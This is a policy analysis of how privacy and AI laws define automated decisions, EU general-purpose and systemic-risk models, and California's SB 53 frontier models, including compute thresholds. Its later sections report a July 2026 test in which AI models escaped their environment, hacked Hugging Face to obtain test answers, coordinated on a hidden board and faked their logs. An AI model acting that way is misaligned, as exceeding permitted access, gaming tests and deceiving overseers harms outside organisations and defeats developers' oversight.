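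Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies as well as governments. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. For decisions that rely on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

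The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. The word "solely" in Article 22 had seemed to exempt credit agencies, because they calculate scores but leave lenders to decide. In the case, a woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court reasoned that if only the lender's decision counted, the agency could avoid Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

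The same reasoning should apply to a company that sells the hiring score to employers, if those employers rely on it heavily. It is less clear how Article 22 would apply to decisions a Michigan examiner made by following the logic trees by hand. European data protection authorities have advised that a token review does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

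California's privacy regulations cover "automated decisionmaking technology", a term that the state's privacy agency narrowed during drafting:

- The December 2023 draft included technology that merely helped a person to decide.
- The November 2024 draft required it to help substantially, meaning that its output was a key factor in the decision.
- The final version, approved in September 2025, requires it to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so that the business decides without human involvement.

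To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the hiring score is a key factor in a recruiter's choice of whom to interview, the 2024 draft would have covered it, but the final regulations exempt it if the recruiter meets those three conditions. An employer could therefore avoid the duties by adding a capable reviewer. This might protect applicants, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the score.

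The agency also narrowed the list of significant decisions by dropping insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. It kept lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment, and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses that use the technology for these decisions must notify people, explain the logic on request, and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

### The spreadsheet objection

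The main objection to such a broad label is that it covers spreadsheets and calculators. Canada's wording covers a calculator used to add up a claimant's payslips, because it assists the official. If every such tool required an impact assessment, departments would spend their time assessing simple arithmetic tools and might pay less attention to programs that could cause real harm.

Exempting tools by name does not solve the problem. California's regulations exclude spreadsheets, calculators and databases, but only if they do not replace human decision-making. The 2024 draft illustrated why this condition is necessary. A firm might run a regression in a spreadsheet to find traits its best managers share, then promote junior staff who have them. The draft treated this as automated decision-making, but did not cover a manager who used a spreadsheet to combine colleagues' scores for each candidate.

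A stronger reply from defenders of the broad label is that rules can limit oversight according to the importance of the decision. A spreadsheet that divides a restaurant bill has no legal effect on anyone, whereas Robodebt's equally simple division created debts. Canada's directive applies this idea by covering only administrative decisions and increasing the duties with the severity of the effects.

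But a law based only on importance would not exempt the official's calculator, because a decision about someone's benefits is important. Lawmakers also have to consider how much of the result the software determines. The official chooses which numbers to add and can question the total, while Robodebt applied a rule to each person's income and inferred a debt unless the person disproved it. The number of people affected also matters, because an official's mistake may affect one claim while an error in a program can affect thousands. None of the three definitions depends on that number.

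Legislators must also decide how to define an important decision. California lists the decisions its regulations cover, so businesses know in advance what is covered, but the regulations don't reach any decision missing from the list. The GDPR's phrase "similarly significantly affects" can cover decisions that nobody thought to list, but it leaves businesses uncertain about what it covers. The GDPR's rules began to apply in 2018, and credit agencies had to wait until 2023 for the court to rule on scores. Kaplow described this trade-off between rules and standards.

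### The benefits rule program

The broader label covers the benefits rule program, even though officials wrote its rules, wherever the law also covers the body that runs it.

| | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal departments | Public bodies and companies | Larger or data-heavy businesses |
| Role of the software | Assists or replaces human judgement | Decides alone, or produces a score on which others rely heavily | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
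| Decisions covered | Administrative decisions | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | A list, including jobs and lending |
| Is the benefits rule program covered? | Yes, if a federal department acquired it after April 2020 | Yes, though another law may authorise its use | No |

California's regulations do not cover the program because a welfare agency is not a business and public benefits are not on the regulations' list of covered decisions. Article 22 does cover it, even though a clerk types in each claimant's income, because the clerk has no say in the result. If a benefits law authorises the automation, that law must include safeguards, such as a way to contest a decision. But claimants can complain only if they notice that the program has counted their income twice, and correcting one claim leaves the faulty rule in place for everyone else.

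Canada's directive gives more of the work to the department. At level III, an official would have to make the final decision on all 100,000 claims, and might approve the wrong amounts without recalculating them. Testing would take less work and be more likely to find the error. If the department calculated a few dozen varied claims by hand and compared the results with the program's, it would find the double counting in the first claim that the faulty rule affected.

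## What counts as a "general-purpose AI model"

One chapter of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, regardless of how anyone uses the models. Laws on automated decisions, by contrast, apply to a welfare agency or a bank because of what it uses software to decide. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT, which can write code, answer legal questions and summarise a novel. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

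All providers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk.

### The label

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It does not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform to qualify.

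Officials added a number in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They normally treat a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or turn text into images or video

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. It chose language, image and video outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, while images and video can serve many purposes.

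The number comes from recital 98, which suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data. A single compute threshold can reflect both size and data because training compute for many language models is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

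The compute threshold does not always agree with the recital. In the Commission's own sample, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another model had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 FLOP and put it above the threshold. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academic and other non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

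The two conditions are only an indication, and the Commission's examples show how the definition can override them. A model trained on a broad range of text using 10^24 FLOP is probably general-purpose. A model that used as much computation but only transcribes speech is not, even though it produces text, because it does one narrow task. The Commission also excludes models that only sharpen images or compose songs. Chess and weather models trained with that much computation are also narrow, and they fail the output condition too. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks.

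Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. None of these duties requires a provider to test whether its model is dangerous.

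### Systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

This definition compares models with one another, and the European Commission does not read it as setting a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model released in 2028 is as good at hacking as the best models of 2025. It could cause the same damage, but it might not count as having high-impact capabilities, because newer models would have overtaken it.

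A model can enter this class in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Second, the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
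- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or indications of it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of ability, taking account of the model's autonomy, its capacity to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
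- the number of registered end users

The Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose. A model that could design dangerous viruses but do nothing else would probably be too narrow to qualify, so the Commission could not designate it, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

Once a model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
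- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces this chapter
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins.

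The provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof. It can submit test scores, or forecasts if training is unfinished, along with details such as the model's size and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing the classification, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by showing that its model refuses requests for help with hacking.

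The duties continue while the Commission decides, and they end only if it accepts the provider's arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

### Adding up compute

The 10^25 threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later rounds of training and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model produces) if that data is not public. Developers must also count the computation used to generate examples they discard, so if they generate 100 answers and train on the best 10, they count the computation for all 100.

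Developers can leave failed experiments, safety tests and the generation of public synthetic data out of a model's compute total. If they distil a model, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs, they can also leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train one model and distil much of its ability into a second model whose total stays below 10^25 FLOP.

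Suppose a developer uses 8×10^24 FLOP in its main training run, 1.5×10^24 to generate private synthetic data, and 1×10^24 to train further on that data. The total is 1.05×10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer made the synthetic data public, it could leave out the compute used to generate it. The total would then be 9×10^24, and the presumption would no longer apply even though the model would be identical.

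The Commission also accepts compute estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1×10^25.

The count continues after release. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, even if the provider markets a later version under a new name. This stops providers from resetting the total by renaming a product. The same rule may also delay the duties for a new version from an old training run, because providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

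### The one-third rule

Many companies modify models that others have trained, for example by training them further on medical records. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

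Suppose developer A trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. Company B modifies it with 8×10^24 FLOP, and company C then modifies B's version with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. A third of A's total is 10^25 FLOP, so B stays below the threshold and C exceeds it. C would also stay below the threshold if it were based on the version C received, because that version took 3.8×10^25 FLOP in total, a third of which is about 1.27×10^25.

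| Modification | Compared with | One third | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adds 8×10^24 | A's model, 3×10^25 | 1×10^25 | No |
| C adds 1.2×10^25 | A's model, 3×10^25 | 1×10^25 | Yes |
| C adds 1.2×10^25 | B's version, 3.8×10^25 | about 1.27×10^25 | No |

The guidelines refer to "the original model" without addressing a chain of modifications. The phrase more naturally refers to A's model, because B never became a provider and its version has no separate legal status. C would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. Its documentation and copyright duties would cover only its own changes. If A had made both modifications itself, they would be part of the lifecycle of one model with a total of 5×10^25 FLOP.

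Developers often keep their training compute secret, so B may not know A's total. If B cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, about 3.3×10^24. B's modification exceeds that, so in that case B becomes a provider after all. The guidelines also do not say whether to add up repeated modifications by one company. If B made two changes of 8×10^24 each, both would be below 10^25, but together they would exceed it.

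The Commission uses a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for those who modify large models. But modifications that use little compute can matter too. For example, a company might remove a model's safeguards with a short round of training that uses far less than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, that could count as a significant change in systemic risk, whereas the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third.

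The rule may leave another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a company adds 2×10^24 FLOP to someone else's model of 9×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25. The company would not normally count as the modified model's provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer's own model is still below the threshold. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

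### Several models in one product

The duties in this chapter apply to models, but a product that combines several models is a system. The European Commission treats AI agents, which can take actions such as calling other software, as AI systems, even though an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model.

Each model's provider therefore has the duties for that model, and the company that sells the product has any duties the Act sets for systems. For example, the company may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, or meet the high-risk requirements if it sells the product for screening job applicants. It does not have to assess the systemic risk of the combined models.

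The company that assembles the product can still be a model provider. If it trained the models, selling the product also places them on the market. If it obtained them outside the EU from a developer that had clearly prohibited their use in the EU, it becomes their provider when it sells the product there.

The guidelines require developers to add together the compute of different models when they combine the models' weights, for example by averaging them or by starting to train one model from the weights of another. Suppose a company has six models that each took 2×10^24 FLOP. If it merges their weights into one model, the total is 1.2×10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If it connects them with a scaffold instead, each model stays far below the threshold, however much ability the scaffold adds.

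### Three of the test systems

The large harmless model took 2×10^26 FLOP to train. Assuming that it generates language and can do many tasks, it is general-purpose and the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Its provider can contest that presumption, but finding no dangerous abilities may not be enough. If the model is among the best at translation, mathematics and other harmless work, the provider will struggle to deny that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider would then have to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite those capabilities, and that safeguards are not the only reason. Until the Commission agreed, the provider would have to keep testing the model and reporting incidents.

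The efficient dangerous model took 5×10^24 FLOP, so it is general-purpose if it can do many tasks, but the presumption does not apply. The Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated their model. Designation would fit this model if regulators knew how good it was at hacking. But the provider has no duty under this chapter to test for that ability, and the systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. By then the model may have been on the market for months. If the model were released as open source, the provider would not need to keep technical documentation before designation.

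Designation works less well for the assembled system. Each of its models took 2×10^24 FLOP to train and is probably general-purpose, but none has impressive abilities alone, and the Commission cannot designate the whole product. The Commission might rely on the Annex XIII criterion that includes a model's autonomy and tools, which it says can be decisive for models in agents. It could then argue that the other models are tools of whichever model directs the work, and designate that one. It is unclear from the guidelines whether this would be allowed, and the argument would be harder to make if an ordinary program, rather than a model, divided up the work.

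### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

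The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about 30 others.

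The first serious dispute concerns models that companies were still testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Huxiu sees a structural gap in the Act because Article 3(63) excludes models used for development before they reach the market.

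*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission would also have a good argument for covering a model tested in-house if it came from the same main training run as a model already on the market, since the Commission counts both as one model. A model from a new training run that the developer never intended to release would be harder to cover. Yet the Act can require notification before training ends, which suggests that legislators did not intend every duty to start only at release.

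As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold or any decision on a provider's challenge. Article 52(6) (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets.

The 10^25 threshold has not changed either in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments and appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, but the Commission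 had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher threshold would free more providers from the systemic-risk duties, but the Commission would then have to find and designate any dangerous models that fell below it.

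## What counts as a "frontier model"

California's main law on advanced AI also relies on training compute, but its threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

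### The test in SB 53

The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four terms that build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation.
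- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The compute threshold determines whether a company has any duties at all, and the revenue threshold determines whether it has the heavier ones.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
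| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |

In its safety framework, a company has to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model from theft. The state does not say how safe a model must be. Each company writes its own framework and can be penalized for breaking it. A large frontier developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

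A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train would have only the first three duties in the table. A company with $100 billion in revenue would have none of them if its largest model took 9×10^25 operations.

### Counting the computation

The total includes computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations in the original run and 3×10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. The law does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments, which the European Commission's guidelines cover in detail. It also does not mention the computation used to train a stronger model that a developer then distils into a smaller one.

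Companies that modify other people's models will usually have no duties. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train and trains it further with 10^24. The result is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computation "the person has used", and this company used a hundredth of the threshold. On the most natural reading, it can remove the model's safeguards and release the new version without publishing anything about it.

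A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but whether the model is a frontier model depends on the computation that went into it. If something went wrong during training, after 6×10^25 operations, the company could argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model.

SB 53 covers the large harmless model, which used twice the threshold amount of training compute. Unlike EU law, it gives the developer no way to argue for an exemption. The efficient dangerous model used a twentieth of the threshold, so the law does not cover it, and no state agency can designate it for coverage. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

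Treating the assembled system as a single model would rarely bring it under SB 53. A lawyer could argue for this reading because the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might describe several models joined by a scaffold. But each component took 2×10^24 operations, so the system would need more than 50 of them to exceed the threshold. The benefits rule program and the hiring score are not foundation models, and nobody would expect a law about catastrophes to cover them.

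### Earlier laws and other states

The 10^26 figure is older than SB 53. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics predicted that such a test would become obsolete because it would cover routine development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps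 the compute threshold but drops the requirements that companies undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Amendments signed with it brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that much of the final text is copied from SB 53. Illinois then enacted S.B. 315, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes in its comparison of state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the same three kinds of duty in all three states.

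| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Relation to SB 53 | – | Copies its definitions of foundation model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | Similar framework, inspired by SB 53 |
| Kinds of duty | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | The same | The same |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so any gap in that definition will exist in New York too.

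### What counts as a "critical safety incident"

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

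A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

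A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Suppose a frontier model escaped its developer's control and disabled a retail chain's payment systems, causing $200 million in losses but no injuries. Under the narrower bill, the developer would not have to report this unless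 the model had also deceived the developer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it kept them in a test environment without open access to the internet. The models got out of the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers, and broke into its systems to look for them. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

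The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, and OpenAI described the other as a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

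The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of events, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

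Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it.

### Why California received no report

OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it involved a frontier model and was one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. People discussing the case publicly have often treated these two conditions as one.

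The state's clearest statement came at a hearing on August 10, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not say whether he meant the compute threshold or the level of harm. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Because that comment is about which incidents count, it suggests that the office was relying on the incident definition.

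Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, treated the two conditions as separate problems at the same hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She said the "primary problem" was that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying. The secondary problem was that the law's definition of loss of control requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Her remark about the thresholds does not show that OpenAI's models were below the compute threshold in July 2026, because a company below it in September 2025 could easily have crossed it by then.

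Kyla Guru, a witness from Anthropic, gave the only direct evidence at the hearing that the frontier label could matter. She said that one of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether California should lower its threshold. Her testimony supports a criticism of the label, but it concerns Anthropic's models, not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

The wording of the incident definition alone explains most of the outcome. No one has reported a death or injury, so the break-in does not qualify as a harmful loss of control or a harmful theft of model weights. It also caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. KQED gave this explanation in July, and it holds even if both models took far more than 10^26 operations to train.

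The deception category is less clear, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing left it out, describing the duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The law exempts incidents during evaluations only in the deception category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception, although KQED and Mission Local both suggested a broader exemption. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so if its agents faked their logs to hide from the company, they may have used deceptive techniques against their developer that the exemption does not cover.

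OpenAI would still have a defence, since the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Stealing the answers to a test is far less harmful than killing 50 people. But models that can break into a company without help and conceal their activity have shown abilities that a much more damaging attack would need. Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, so his statement does not settle how the law applies to the faked logs.

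California's Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Its main proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would address both possible gaps. Broader incident reporting would fix an incident definition that is too narrow, and baseline standards for all AI companies would make the compute threshold matter less. We therefore cannot tell from the proposals which condition the July incident failed to meet. The evidence suggests it was the incident definition, but the state has not publicly ruled out the compute threshold.

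### The same incident under EU law

OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents.

The difference may depend on which models are involved, because the Act excludes models still in development. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but if only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied.

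California's SB 53 avoids this gap because it defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, and requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use. California's duty therefore depends less on a model's release than the EU's does, and more on the amount of harm.

### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's suggested definition would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring proof that anyone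 was hurt. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to exempt smaller developers and to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its change of position may be partly self-interested. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive who warned that competitors might struggle to pay for precautions that OpenAI can afford. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". The cost is a reason to be careful about which companies must monitor their models continuously, but a much weaker reason to exempt any company from reporting a break-in.

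Newsom went further in September, when he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It led to the November report, which recommends that the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which currently write their own
- require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
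- expand incident reporting
- require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Legislators introduced several bills on December 7, including AB 1 and SB 27, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *RTFB*.

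Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the July incident. Its main test used the same 10^26 figure, so he may think that OpenAI's models exceeded it. But he was referring to several ways the bill could have applied, and his opinion is only weak evidence of how much computation the models took.

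### When a company applies the label to itself

Companies also use "frontier model" in their voluntary policies, where they can define the term themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety testing report it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

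In ordinary usage, the set of models that count as "frontier" changes over time, much like the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities. OpenAI's statement made sense if "frontier" meant the most advanced models at the time, but readers had no fixed test to check it against.

Since January 2026, a large frontier developer that releases a new frontier model in California has had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. It can no longer avoid this by deciding that the model is not at the frontier, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model below that threshold, the company can still say that it is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did in 2025. Outsiders would also find it hard to dispute a claim that a model is below the threshold, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

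Because the number is fixed, SB 53 will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier once many companies can afford 10^26 operations, unless the legislature changes the definition.

### The case for a narrow label

SB 53's defenders can accept that the label misses some dangerous models, as the legislature did in the law's findings. The legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

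One advantage of this approach is that companies can predict whether the law will cover them. A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, and it knows last year's revenue, so it can budget for a safety framework, hire staff and keep the right records from the beginning. A start-up far below 10^26 operations can tell that the law doesn't apply to it without paying a lawyer to assess whether its product is dangerous.

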